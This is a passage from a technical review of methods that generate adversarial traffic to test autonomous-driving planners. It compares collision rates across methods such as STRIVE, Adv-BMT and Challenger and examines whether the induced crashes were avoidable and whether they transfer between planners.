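The paths also transferred poorly between planners. Those computed on P3 raised NMP's collision rate from 14.5% to 24.2%, about a third of the increase caused by paths computed on NMP itself. P3 collided in 6.8% of scenes when the paths were computed on a simple imitation-learning planner, a lower rate than in ordinary traffic.

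KING ran each scene for 20 seconds in the CARLA simulator, with the ego vehicle replanning as the traffic changed, then used gradients to adjust the other cars' controls and ran the scene again. Moving an adversarial vehicle directly changes its distance to the ego vehicle, but it also changes what the ego vehicle observes and therefore where it goes. To include that second effect, the gradient has to be computed through the sensors and the planner, which is slow and often impossible because a simulator's cameras have no usable gradient.

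Hanselmann and colleagues ignored the second effect. Each update treats the ego vehicle's last path as fixed and moves the adversarial vehicle towards it. The next run then shows how the ego vehicle responds. The method therefore has to run the planner many times, but it doesn't need access to the planner's internals.

With three minutes of computing per scene, KING found a crash in 82.5% of scenes for a planner that received a top-down view of the true traffic. Using the full gradient lowered this to 75.8% in the same time because each step took longer. The best black-box method, an evolutionary search called CMA-ES, reached 68.3%. Random search reached 66.7%, so finding most of these crashes did not require a sophisticated method.

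KING also made TransFuser, which drives from camera and lidar input, crash in about 80% of scenes with four other cars. KING's realism is fairly basic. The other cars follow the bicycle model, stay on the road and avoid each other, but nothing makes them drive like people. A rule-based driver with full knowledge of the traffic could not find a safe path in about 20% of the scenes.

### Searching inside a learned model of traffic

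A car can obey the bicycle model and still behave in ways that hardly any driver would. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion et al., 2021) addresses this with STRIVE, which searches for accident-prone scenarios within a model trained on real traffic from nuScenes. The model represents each road user's future as a short list of numbers, called a latent vector. A decoder turns all the vectors together into paths, so that each path depends on the others, and a bicycle model keeps every path drivable. The traffic model also estimates how likely each vector is, given the road and the road users' recent motion.

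STRIVE starts from eight seconds of recorded traffic, keeps the first two fixed and changes the other six. In each round it

1. decodes the vectors into paths and runs the planner on them;
2. adjusts a separate vector for the ego vehicle until the traffic model reproduces the path the planner chose;
3. adjusts the other vehicles' vectors to bring one of them closer to that reproduced path.

The second step gives STRIVE a differentiable stand-in for the planner, so STRIVE needs only the planner's output. In tests with a rule-based planner, the stand-in's path at the end of the search was on average 1.23 metres from the planner's actual path.

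The third step doesn't choose the attacker in advance. It minimises

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \delta^i_t\,\lVert y^i_t - \hat y_t\rVert^2, \qquad \delta^i_t = \frac{e^{-\lVert y^i_t - \hat y_t\rVert}}{\sum_{j,s} e^{-\lVert y^j_s - \hat y_s\rVert}},$$

where $y^i_t$ is the position of vehicle $i$ and $\hat y_t$ that of the stand-in. The weights $\delta$ concentrate on the closest encounter. If one vehicle comes within 2 metres and another within 6, with nothing else nearby, the closer one gets 98% of the weight. The search then works almost entirely on that vehicle.

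STRIVE also penalises unlikely vectors, but it multiplies each vehicle's penalty by one minus its share of that weight. The closer vehicle in the example would face only 2% of the normal penalty. Rempe and colleagues reduced the penalty this way because the training data contained no collisions, and a strong penalty made it hard to cause one. The model of normal driving therefore has the least influence on the vehicle that matters most to the collision. The bicycle model still limits how that vehicle can move, and the other traffic stays close to normal.

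The main test used a rule-based planner that replanned five times a second. The planner collided in 27.4% of the altered scenes, compared with 1.2% of the same scenes before the changes. Rempe and colleagues had first selected fewer than 500 promising scenes from 1,200, so the rate for randomly chosen traffic would probably be lower. The most common crash was head-on, and because the planner couldn't change lanes, a better forecast wouldn't have let it swerve.

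To test realism, Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with an AdvSim-style search that changed one car's accelerations without a traffic model. The ego vehicle only replayed its recorded path in this test. STRIVE's attackers accelerated about half as hard on average (0.98 versus 2.00 m/s²) and left the drivable area in fewer scenes (10.8% versus 16.5%). Their trajectories were also much more likely under the traffic model, but that result is partly circular because STRIVE used the same model in its search.

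### Steering a generative model

STRIVE took six to seven minutes to alter a scene with ten vehicles. Later methods train a model to generate traffic and steer the traffic towards a collision as the model generates it. *Safe-Sim* (Chang, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2024) did this with a diffusion model. *AdvDiffuser* (2024) is another such method.

At each of the small corrections that turn noise into a path, the model estimates the finished path $\hat\tau_0$ from the noisy version $\tau_k$. Safe-Sim then shifts the estimate:

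$$\tilde\tau_0 = \hat\tau_0 - \alpha\,\Sigma_k\,\nabla_{\tau_k} J(\hat\tau_0).$$

Here $J$ is a cost that is lower for more dangerous paths, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift, and $\Sigma_k$ is the model's noise level at that stage. The shifts are therefore larger early on, when the path is still vague, and later corrections can smooth out their effects.

The cost function favors paths close to the ego vehicle and also accounts for relative speed and time to collision. Other terms keep vehicles near their routes and stop them from hitting each other. One weight controls whether a vehicle attacks, so the same model can drive both the attacker and the ordinary traffic. The method requires the ego vehicle's future position, either known or estimated, but not access to the planner's internals. The simulator runs only the first few steps of each path before every vehicle replans, so the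 planner and the traffic react to each other throughout.

Chang and colleagues also let the user choose the kind of collision. The user supplies a rough path, such as one that ends in a side impact. Safe-Sim adds noise to this path, and the model then removes the noise. A little noise preserves the requested collision, while more noise lets the model replace unnatural parts of the path with ordinary driving.

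In *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a model that controls the car most likely to cross the ego vehicle's route and steers it toward a collision only once the two are close. In CARLA, turning on the collision cost raised collisions per kilometre from 5.68 to 20.77 for PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner with access to the true traffic. Even without that cost, the planner collided once every 176 metres, which is far from normal traffic. The tests covered only ten routes.

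A cost function can push a model towards a crash but can't guarantee one. *CCFM* (2026) criticises diffusion methods for this reason and proposes hard constraints instead.

### Faster generation, and crashes that nobody asked for

Diffusion is slow because the network runs once for every correction, often 100 times per plan. *RiskFlow* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to turn noise into a full list of accelerations and yaw rates in a single run. RiskFlow then improves this list with 30 gradient steps, whose objective has one term for the distance to other vehicles and another for leaving the road. The simulator runs half a second of this plan before RiskFlow plans again.

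On 100 nuScenes scenes with five controlled vehicles, RiskFlow took 49 seconds per scene. CTG, the fastest diffusion method in the comparison, took 100 seconds, and CTG++ took 18 minutes. RiskFlow also had the best realism score, 0.74 compared with 0.64 for CTG and 0.32 for STRIVE. The score combines time spent off the road, distance from the recorded paths and differences from human acceleration. STRIVE caused more collisions than RiskFlow.

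RiskFlow steers the vehicles it controls towards the nearest vehicle it doesn't control, and the test counts a collision between any two vehicles. No particular planner is under attack, so the collision rate shows how dangerous the traffic is but can't show whether a planner failed.

The collisions also owe little to the steering. Li and colleagues ran the one-step network with and without each cost and counted the share of scenes with a collision:

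| Controlled vehicles | No steering | Road cost only | Road and collision costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 38% | 39% |
| 3 | 50% | 39% | 40% |
| 4 | 51% | 42% | 43% |
| 5 | 49% | 44% | 46% |
| 10 | 47% | 40% | 41% |

Adding the collision cost to the road cost produced one or two more crashes in 100 scenes. The network crashed more often with no steering, so most of the collisions seem to come from its own driving errors. Those collisions may still be useful for testing, but the crash counts would be misleading as evidence of a successful attack. A study of steered traffic needs a baseline that runs the same model without the collision cost.

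### Starting from the crash

Adv-BMT starts with the collision. It chooses a moment on the ego vehicle's recorded path and places another car in contact with the ego vehicle, with a random heading and a similar speed. It then works backwards to find how that car could have got there.

The underlying model was trained on recorded traffic to predict motion forward and backward in time, in half-second steps. At each step it picks one of 1,089 combinations of acceleration and yaw rate. To predict backward, it applies the bicycle model from the cut-in example with a negative $\Delta t$. The ego vehicle and the rest of the traffic repeat their recorded movements.

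Liu and colleagues reject paths on which the attacker hardly moves and waits for the ego vehicle. They also reject paths with curvature above 0.8 per metre, but this still allows a turning radius of 1.25 metres, whereas an ordinary car needs about 5 metres. How realistic the paths are therefore depends mostly on what the model learned from real traffic.

In 500 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, Adv-BMT produced a collision with the ego vehicle every time, compared with 58% of the time for SEAL, 53% for STRIVE and 47% for CAT. Adv-BMT took about one second per scene and STRIVE nearly ten. Adv-BMT produced several different crashes from the same scene, while the others gave almost the same path each time. However, its attackers hit other traffic in 39% of scenes, the highest rate in the comparison. Its speeds and accelerations were roughly as realistic as STRIVE's.

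The 100% rate follows from the design, since the method sets up the crash before it generates anything else. It needs only a recorded path, not access to a planner, so it doesn't test how a planner would react. If an ego vehicle travelling at 10 m/s brakes slightly and is running half a second late, it is still 5 metres short of the planned point of impact when the attacker gets there. The attacker, following a fixed path, may pass in front without touching it. STRIVE caused collisions in 43.7% of scenes when the ego vehicle replayed its recorded path, but in 27.4% with the rule-based planner, which could react.

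*CrashDiffuser* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in choosing the type of crash. It requested head-on, side and rear crashes from the same starting scene. Switching between types was harder when the target vehicle could react, because its reactions changed where the two vehicles could meet.

Liu and colleagues partly restored this interaction in a separate experiment that trained a driving agent. Their generator used the agent's recent drives in place of the recorded human path, so the crashes it generated changed as the agent's driving changed. The agent still couldn't influence an attack once the generator had computed it.

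## When an induced crash counts against the planner

A sufficiently hostile driver can hit any car, so a high collision rate may be due to an aggressive attack and not to a weakness in the planner. In *SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker picks each move from those to which a traffic model assigns the highest probability. It hit the ego vehicle in 20.3% of scenes when it had 10 moves to choose from, and in 76.1% when it had 20. The ego vehicle was replaying a recorded drive in both cases, so a planner could not have caused the increase.

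At speed $v$, with reaction time $t_r$ and constant braking $b$, a car needs a distance of

$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

to stop. At 15 m/s, with a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 6 m/s², this is 15 + 18.75 metres, or about 34 metres. If a stationary obstacle appears 20 metres ahead, the ego vehicle covers 15 metres before it starts to brake and hits the obstacle at 12.8 m/s. Swerving hardly helps. In the third of a second that remains, a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s² moves the car less than 30 centimetres.

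No planner with that reaction time could avoid this crash from 15 m/s. At 10 m/s, however, the car would stop in 18.3 metres, and a careful driver might already have slowed down if the obstacle came out from between parked vans. Whether a crash was avoidable depends on the moment considered, because every crash becomes unavoidable just before impact. In *ScenePilot*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore leave out the last 0.8 seconds before a collision when they check whether the ego vehicle could still have avoided it.

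### Keeping only scenes with an escape

The simplest filter keeps a scene only if someone can find a safe path through it. After STRIVE causes a crash, a second search keeps the other vehicles on their paths and looks for a plausible path that lets the ego vehicle avoid them. Rempe and colleagues found such a path for 86.8% of the crashes involving their rule-based planner. They succeeded least often when another car hit the ego vehicle from behind, which is often the following driver's fault.

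The second search is given the whole attack in advance, so it may find an escape that begins before the attacker has done anything unusual, which no planner could copy.

ScenePilot also assumes a best-case response from the ego vehicle, with an instant reaction, the hardest possible braking, and the option to steer. Without a reaction time, a car at 15 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² stops in 18.75 metres, so the obstacle at 20 metres would count as avoidable. Ruan and colleagues chose this loose limit because ordinary safety distances would exclude many crashes that are difficult but physically possible to avoid.

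They also generated 100 left-turn scenes against CARLA's built-in autopilot and ran several driving systems through them. The autopilot crashed in 11% of the scenes, a rule-based agent in 77% and a controller trained by reinforcement learning in 88%. A crash was clearly avoidable in most of the scenes. But the reinforcement-learning controller receives only four inputs: the distance to its next waypoint, its forward speed, its turning speed and whether a vehicle is in front. It has no information about a car approaching from the side, so even an avoidable crash may not be a planning mistake.

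SaFeR tests for an escape while it generates the attack. For each possible next state $s$ it estimates

$$V(s) = \min_{\pi}\ \max_{t}\ h(s_t),$$

where $\pi$ is any way of driving the ego vehicle, and $h$ is −1 while the two cars are more than 0.3 metres apart and 16 otherwise. If $V(s)$ is negative, some way of driving avoids the attacker. A network trained on 300,000 simulated encounters estimates this value, and the attacker takes the move that brings it closest to the ego vehicle while $V$ stays at or below zero.

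To check the result, Cui and colleagues let Diffusion Planner, a learned planner that works from road users' positions and a map, drive the ego vehicle. It avoided a crash in 86.5% of SaFeR's scenes, and in 52.7% when they removed the constraint on $V$. It avoided a crash in 32.4% of the scenes from Adv-BMT, which starts from the crash and works backwards.

A crash by Diffusion Planner shows only that Diffusion Planner failed, so it doesn't support Cui and colleagues' conclusion that most of Adv-BMT's collisions were theoretically unavoidable. Keeping only the scenes where Diffusion Planner avoids a crash would also remove the scenes that a test of Diffusion Planner should find.

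### Comparing the planner with a reference driver

Regulators have approached the problem through driver models. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, prohibits automated lane keeping systems from causing collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. According to *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), the regulation derives benchmarks from models of human drivers in three types of scenario.

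The planner is compared with a "careful and competent" driver, and both words leave room for judgement. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) interprets "careful" as noticing risks in time and "competent" as handling a critical situation well. A driver model that is too careful would make slow, obstructive driving the standard, while crashes caused by poor planning would not count against the planner if the model were too unskilled to avoid them.

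*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to adversarial traffic. Its system, CARS, repeatedly selects the most threatening car nearby and uses a diffusion model to steer it towards the ego vehicle. To judge a crash, CARS keeps the attacker's path fixed and has a reference driver control the ego vehicle's speed along its original route. The crash counts against the planner if the reference driver would not have crashed.

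The main reference is the Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM) from Regulation 157. It reacts after 0.75 seconds, brakes at up to 4 m/s² for a possible danger and at up to 6 m/s² for an imminent one, and builds up its braking gradually. Xiao and colleagues repeated the check with a Japanese driver model, CC-JP, and with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe distances. The table gives the share of crashes that each reference would have avoided:

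| Planner and traffic | FSM | CC-JP | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original planner, nuScenes | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |
| Simpler diffusion planner, nuScenes | 87.8% | 80.0% | 96.7% |
| CTG planner, nuScenes | 86.0% | 80.0% | 92.4% |
| AD4CHE, Chinese highways | 76.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| RounD, German roundabout | 57.5% | 52.0% | 70.7% |

Many of the original planner's failures were serious. Comfortable braking would have been enough in 36% of the crashes that FSM would have avoided, and only 7% came close to requiring an emergency stop.

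Replacing the planner without retraining the attacker reduced the number of crashes, but most were still avoidable, in nearly the same proportion as before. The figures imply about 180 crashes with the simpler planner and 315 with CTG, compared with 408 for the original. If the number of runs was the same, the attack lost more than half of its effect against the simpler planner and almost a quarter against CTG. All three planners are diffusion models, so this is a narrow test of whether the attack transfers to other planners.

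The drop on other datasets is harder to interpret because the reference driver can brake but not steer. On a roundabout, where cars approach from the side, it may crash when a small swerve would have prevented it. Xiao and colleagues therefore treat their figures as lower bounds on the share of preventable crashes.

The same limitation may explain why only 7.3% of STRIVE's crashes counted against the planner in their comparison, whereas Rempe and colleagues had found ways to avoid 86.8%. The tests used different planners and scenes, but head-on crashes were the most common type in the original STRIVE tests, and braking rarely prevents them.

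Fixing the attacker's path has the opposite effect. The attacker kept adjusting to the planner, but its recorded path is replayed unchanged against the reference driver. As with Adv-BMT's fixed attacks, slowing down a little may be enough to make the attacker miss, so some crashes may count as avoidable only because the path was fixed.

"Responsibility" is also a stronger word than the test supports, because a careful driver can often avoid a crash that is legally someone else's fault. CARS rewards its attacker for approaching and hitting the ego vehicle and checks the planner only afterwards, so the attacker isn't trained to cause crashes attributable to the planner.

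### Fixing roles and timing in advance

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, deal with hindsight by writing down when the ego vehicle may respond. Signal temporal logic expresses rules about measurable quantities over time. Part of their rule for a lead car that brakes is

$$\mathbf{F}_{[0.8,\,2]}\ \mathbf{G}_{[0,\,1]}\ \big(a_{\text{lead}} < -3.5\ \text{m/s}^2\big).$$

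$\mathbf{F}$ means "at some time in this interval" and $\mathbf{G}$ means "throughout this interval". The lead car must therefore start braking harder than 3.5 m/s² between 0.8 and 2 seconds into the scene, and keep braking that hard for a full second. The rule also requires that the ego vehicle would hit the lead car by carrying on as before.

The attack becomes observable at a time $t^*$, when the lead car starts braking harder than 2 m/s² and keeps it up for 0.4 seconds. The ego vehicle has to follow its original path until 0.6 seconds after $t^*$. From then on, its own rules apply, such as

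$$\mathbf{G}_{[t^*+0.6,\ T]}\ (\text{gap} > 0.5\ \text{m}),$$

where $T$ is the end of the five-second scene.

Each rule may change only one vehicle's path. The method first computes the attack against an ego vehicle that doesn't react, then holds the attacker's path fixed while it computes the ego vehicle's response. When the ego vehicle's rules could also move the attacker, the share of valid scenes fell from 71% to 1%, because the easiest way to keep the ego vehicle safe was to cancel the attack. When the method computed both paths together, 41% of cut-ins hit the unreacting ego vehicle, although the rules required only an unsafe gap.

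The response still comes from a search that is given the attacker's whole path, so Zeng and colleagues added a simpler check. In it, the ego vehicle keeps to its original path until 0.6 seconds after the attack becomes observable, then brakes steadily in its lane. This avoided a crash in all 284 valid scenes and never required braking harder than 2 m/s².

Learned planners still failed in some of these scenes, either by leaving the road or by causing a collision. Being hit from behind didn't count as a failure. On 100 scenes from CommonRoad, a collection of traffic scenarios for testing planners, Flow Planner's failure rate rose from 4% before the attack to 18% after it, and Diffusion Planner's rose from 3% to 13%. The 3% is low partly because Zeng and colleagues kept only scenes in which Diffusion Planner's initial plan was safe.

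They then made the attacks harder. The attacker now brakes to a standstill, and by the time the ego vehicle may respond, it must already need more than 4 m/s² to stop at a safe distance. The table compares failure rates on the same cases under the milder and the harder attack:

| Attack | Cases | Flow Planner | Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead car brakes, CommonRoad | 82 | 14% → 57% | 9% → 28% |
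| Lead car brakes, nuScenes | 64 | 13% → 42% | 8% → 11% |
| Cut-in, nuScenes | 62 | 9% → 58% | 2% → 15% |

In the nuScenes braking scenes, the harder attacks raised the median deceleration needed to avoid contact from 0.5 to 2.0 m/s², which is still only moderate braking. A planner that crashes in 42% of such scenes therefore has a real weakness.

A planner's failure rate also depends on how hard the scenes are. Flow Planner failed in 17% of the avoidable nuScenes scenes from the original method, but in 46% of the scenes from a competing generator, even though both sets passed the same checks. A report of a failure rate should therefore state how hard the scenes were, as well as prove that the crashes were avoidable.

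### How the assumptions change the count

The choice of reaction time and braking decides which crashes a filter excuses. These are the stopping distances at 15 m/s under the assumptions above:

| Standard | Reaction time | Braking | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening example | 1 s | 6 m/s² | 33.8 m |
| Instant reaction, as in ScenePilot | none | 6 m/s² | 18.8 m |
| FSM, as used in CARS | 0.75 s | up to 6 m/s², building up gradually | 33.5 m |
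| Temporal-logic study | 0.6 s | up to 4.5 m/s² | 34.0 m |

Three of the four give similar distances at 30 m/s, but only by coincidence. The opening example and FSM both give about 105 metres, and the limits in the temporal-logic study give 118.

CARS shows how much the choice of reference model can matter for a single planner. Of the same 408 crashes, 325 count against the planner under CC-JP, 362 under FSM and 396 under RSS. Only 73.8% count under all three.

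These filters also assume that the ego vehicle knows where the attacker is. In the temporal-logic study, $t^*$ depends only on how the attacker moves, so a van that blocks the view wouldn't delay it. At 15 m/s, a vehicle travels 4.5 metres during an extra 0.3 seconds of detection time. Slow detection is part of the failure when the test covers the whole vehicle, but a test of the planner alone should add the delay to the reaction time. Otherwise, the filter will count crashes that began with slow detection against the planner.

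In the cut-in from the previous section, whether the crash counts against the planner depends on what counts as the warning. In the version where the other car braked at 5 m/s², the ego vehicle responded only to the braking, and crashed. A reference driver who also waited for the braking would have crashed too, which would excuse the planner.

Zeng and colleagues instead start timing a cut-in when the other car has moved half a metre sideways, which here takes about 0.75 seconds. The ego vehicle may then respond 1.65 seconds before the lane change ends. By that standard, the crash counts against the planner, because if the ego vehicle brakes at 2 m/s² for those 1.65 seconds and then responds to the other car's braking as before, the two cars never come closer than about 8 metres.

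## End-to-end planners under adversarial traffic, and transfer between them

UniAD, VAD, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive plan from the images of six cameras. If a tester changes another car's coordinates in a recorded scene, the images still show that car in its old place, so the plan stays the same. The test needs new images in which the car has the right size and angle, hides what is behind it and looks like the same car across cameras.

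A planner trained on photographs of real streets may fail in a simulator such as CARLA just because the images look artificial. *Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a neural renderer, a network that turns a map and the positions of all road users into realistic video. Rendering one scene of about 240 frames for all six cameras takes more than six minutes on four GPUs. Rendering every path tried during a search would be far too slow, so Challenger searches using only coordinates and renders the result.

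### How Challenger builds a hostile scene

Challenger starts from a recorded nuScenes scene and picks a car that comes close to the ego vehicle at some point. Everyone else, including the ego vehicle, keeps to the recorded path. At fixed moments, Challenger plans a new path for the chosen car in four steps:

1. A diffusion model produces a batch of candidate paths. It learned from nuPlan, a larger collection of real driving, so the paths look human, but the model has no information about this particular road or its traffic.
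2. A controller steers a simulated car along each candidate. The simulation uses the kinematic bicycle model, and the path that this car manages to drive replaces the candidate.
3. A formula scores each simulated path.
4. Challenger draws a new batch from the old one, favouring paths with good scores. It adds some noise to them and lets the diffusion model remove it, which gives slightly different paths to simulate and score.

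After five rounds, the car follows the best path until the next planning moment.

The score, for which lower is better, is

$$S = 5R + 10C + D .$$

$R$ grows with every time step the car spends off the road, and $C$ with every step in which it touches anything. $D$ measures the distance to the ego vehicle, with more weight on later steps, and runs from 0 for the closest candidate in the batch to 1 for the most distant. The chance of drawing a path is proportional to $e^{-S}$. Among paths that stay on the road and touch nothing, the closest is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as the most distant. A single step of contact adds at least 8.5 to the score and makes a path about 5,000 times less likely to be drawn, so the search brings the car as close to the ego vehicle as it can without a collision.

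Xu and colleagues ruled out contact because their simulation can't model what happens after a crash and the renderer was trained only on crash-free scenes. Challenger also discards a scene if the ego vehicle could no longer drive its recorded path safely. The remaining scenes with the closest encounters make up the Adv-nuSc dataset, which has 156 scenes and 6,115 samples (moments at which a planner has to produce a plan).

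This search does not use a planner, so Adv-nuSc contains traffic that is hostile in general rather than aimed at a particular model. In a trial on 20 scenes, UniAD's collision rate was 6.17% with the full method, 3.49% without the repeated refinement and 0.13% without the scoring. The low rate without scoring suggests that rendering a car on a new path does not by itself make UniAD fail.

### Collision rates on ordinary and hostile scenes

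In an open-loop test, Xu and colleagues gave each planner camera images along the ego vehicle's recorded route and checked whether its three-second plan would hit anything. They ran the planners on the original nuScenes validation images, on the same ordinary scenes after re-rendering, and on Adv-nuSc. The table gives the average of the collision rates within one, two and three seconds:

| Planner | Original images | Re-rendered ordinary scenes | Adv-nuSc | Adv-nuSc relative to re-rendered |
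|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% | 12 times |
| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% | 19 times |
| SparseDrive | 0.107% | 0.156% | 1.026% | 6.6 times |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.099% | 0.163% | 1.671% | 10 times |

The re-rendered scenes are the fairer control because rendering alone raised the collision rate, by 10% for UniAD and up to 65% for DiffusionDrive. Xu and colleagues compare Adv-nuSc with the original images and report larger factors, such as 26.1 for VAD. These factors are relative increases, so VAD's collision rate on Adv-nuSc was 27.1 times its rate on the original images. Later work, including *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, repeats the factor of 26 but omits the comparison with the re-rendered scenes, which would give 19.

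Even a comparison with the re-rendered control somewhat overstates the attack's effect. The control covers all the validation scenes, including quiet ones, whereas Challenger uses only scenes with a car near the ego vehicle and then keeps the closest encounters. A stricter control would render each Adv-nuSc scene a second time with the chosen car on its original path.

Xu and colleagues ran each planner with its own default evaluation settings, so comparing different planners requires more care than comparing results for a single planner. VAD's average collision rate on Adv-nuSc is almost twice UniAD's, but much of the gap comes from collisions within the first second, where VAD's rate is 4.46% and UniAD's is 0.80%. Within three seconds, the rates are 9.08% for VAD and 6.96% for UniAD.

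*FocalAD* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated part of the test with the published versions of two planners. It found the same 1.67% for DiffusionDrive, but its 1.15% for SparseDrive was about an eighth higher than Xu and colleagues' figure. FocalAD's own planner, which gives extra weight to the few road users most relevant to the ego vehicle, reached 0.97%. That is 16% lower than the new SparseDrive figure but only 5% lower than the original one. Small differences on Adv-nuSc are therefore weak evidence that one planner is more robust than another, though papers such as *DIVER* (2025) and *GraphWorld* (2026) now use Adv-nuSc for such comparisons.

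### An overtaking car that seemed about to turn

In one Adv-nuSc scene, the adversarial vehicle is about to overtake the ego vehicle in the lane to its right. UniAD predicts that it will turn right, doesn't give way, and plans a path that hits it. Xu and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that this happens because cars in the right-hand lane usually turned right in the training data. In another scene, a car cuts in from the left while UniAD predicts that it will stay in its lane.

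Another car's path caused these wrong forecasts, as in the attacks on trajectory predictors, but nobody searched for a path that would mislead the forecast. The car only had to do something uncommon near the ego vehicle. Sun and colleagues report that the average error of SparseDrive's best forecast rose from 0.62 metres on ordinary scenes to 1.12 metres across Adv-nuSc, although they give no figure for re-rendered ordinary scenes.

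Other collisions happened despite reasonable forecasts. UniAD planned a path into a vehicle on the right while a car was overtaking on the left. SparseDrive forecast that a car would overtake on the left but still planned a left turn. Xu and colleagues manually reviewed a subset of these two planners' failures and found both kinds, but they don't say how common each was.

The way Challenger selects scenes complicates all these examples. In the 2026 conference version of the study, Xu and colleagues describe the scenes as challenging but solvable because the ego vehicle's recorded path always remains safe. A planner that ignored the adversarial vehicle and copied the human driver, who never encountered it, would therefore have a collision rate of zero. No scene in Adv-nuSc requires the ego vehicle to brake or swerve for the attacker, though the ego vehicle must avoid straying from a path that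 now has less room around it.

An ordinary planning error may be enough to cause a collision in such a scene. On normal nuScenes traffic, Sun and colleagues measured an average error of about 1 metre after three seconds for VAD, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. If the adversarial vehicle leaves less than a metre on one side, an error of that size towards it will cause a collision, even if the planner judged the vehicle correctly.

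Two simple checks would show how much of the rise in collisions comes from the ego vehicle having less room. The first is to add random errors of the usual size to the recorded path and count the collisions. The second is to run a planner without cameras, like the small network that did so well on ordinary nuScenes scenes using only the ego vehicle's past path and speed. If that planner also did well on Adv-nuSc, the dataset would be a poor test of how planners respond to hostile drivers.

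### Whether a scene that defeats one planner defeats another

To study transfer, Xu and colleagues used each planner in turn as a surrogate. They kept only the scenes in which the surrogate's plan collided in at least one sample, then counted how many of those scenes also made each of the other planners collide at least once. Each entry in this table is the failure rate of the column's planner on scenes selected using the row's planner. The last row is an estimate, explained below.

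| Scenes selected because this planner failed | UniAD | VAD | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | – | 81.5% | 51.9% | 63.0% |
| VAD | 68.8% | – | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| SparseDrive | 44.7% | 59.6% | – | 85.1% |
| DiffusionDrive | 51.0% | 56.0% | 80.0% | – |
| No selection (estimate for 156 scenes) | 51.9% | 61.5% | 60.3% | 64.1% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that current end-to-end planners may share common vulnerabilities. The percentages are certainly high, but one collision in any of a scene's roughly 39 samples counts as a failure, so a planner may fail in many scenes whichever ones it receives. If VAD fails in 60% of all the scenes, a failure rate of 59.6% on those that defeated SparseDrive shows no transfer at all. The comparison that matters is between a planner's failure rate on the selected scenes and its rate on all of them:

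$$\text{lift} = \frac{n_{AB}/n_A}{n_B/N} = \frac{N\,n_{AB}}{n_A\,n_B} .$$

Here $N$ is the number of scenes, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers in which planners A and B fail, and $n_{AB}$ is the number in which both fail. A lift of 1 means that B fails at the same rate whether or not A fails.

The study doesn't report the failure rates without selection or the number of scenes, but all twelve percentages fit a single pool in which UniAD fails in 81 scenes, VAD in 96, SparseDrive in 94 and DiffusionDrive in 100. For example, UniAD and VAD would both fail in 66 scenes, giving 66/81 = 81.5% in one direction and 66/96 = 68.8% in the other. Multiples of these counts fit as well. VAD and DiffusionDrive would share 56 failures, so the pool must contain at least 96 + 100 − 56 = 140 scenes. Adv-nuSc, which has 156, is the obvious candidate, though Xu and colleagues don't say that they used it for this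 test.

With 156 scenes, the lift is 1.32 between UniAD and VAD and 1.33 between SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. For the other four pairs, it is between 0.86 and 0.98. On this estimate, the scenes transfer within the first two pairs but not between them, so a failure by UniAD, for example, would not make a failure by SparseDrive more likely.

A larger pool would change part of that conclusion. With 200 scenes, the lift would be 1.7 within the two pairs and 1.1 to 1.3 for the other combinations, which would mean modest transfer between all the planners. But whatever the size of the pool, the lift within the two pairs is 35 to 54% higher than for any other combination.

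The pairs are consistent with the planners' designs. According to Sun and colleagues, UniAD and VAD first forecast what other road users will do and then plan, whereas SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive do both in parallel from shared features. Each planner ran with its default evaluation settings, so two planners may also fail in the same scenes partly because their evaluation code counts collisions in the same way. Running all four through the same evaluation code would show whether this is the case.

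### UniAD and VAD in closed loop

*Driving in Corner Case* tested UniAD and VAD in closed loop, with a generator producing new camera images as the scene changed. The planner first drives through ordinary traffic. In the next run, the attacking car follows whichever of 32 forecast paths looks most dangerous for the route the planner took. The planner can react because it updates its plan twice a second, but the attacker's path is fixed.

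The test covered more than 500 traffic segments from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. A segment counts as completed only if the ego vehicle gets through it. The driving score is a measure of safety, progress and comfort multiplied by the share of the route covered.

| Planner | Segments completed | Share of route covered | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 86.7% → 39.8% | 90.5% → 67.9% | 0.683 → 0.356 |
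| VAD | 80.6% → 40.8% | 84.8% → 64.8% | 0.615 → 0.340 |

Both planners stayed on the road as well as before and drove about as smoothly, so the drop in performance came mainly from collisions and near-collisions. The difference between UniAD and VAD nearly disappeared on Adv-nuSc. In one example, UniAD began to move out of the way but still crashed, while VAD didn't try to avoid the other car.

These results are better evidence of failure in interaction than the open-loop ones, but they don't show how many of the crashes a good planner could have avoided, because the platform, unlike Challenger, doesn't check for a safe path. They also provide no evidence about transfer, because the platform fits each attack to the planner under test and the study doesn't replay attacks fitted to UniAD against VAD, or the reverse.

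The study attributes the failures to the hostile traffic rather than the generated images, and the comparison partly supports this because the runs without an attacker used the same image generator. But UniAD's detection score on nuScenes was 37.9 with original images and 18.5 with generated ones. Poor detection may do little harm in ordinary traffic but a lot when a car cuts in a few metres ahead, so some of the loss could come from the images and the traffic together.

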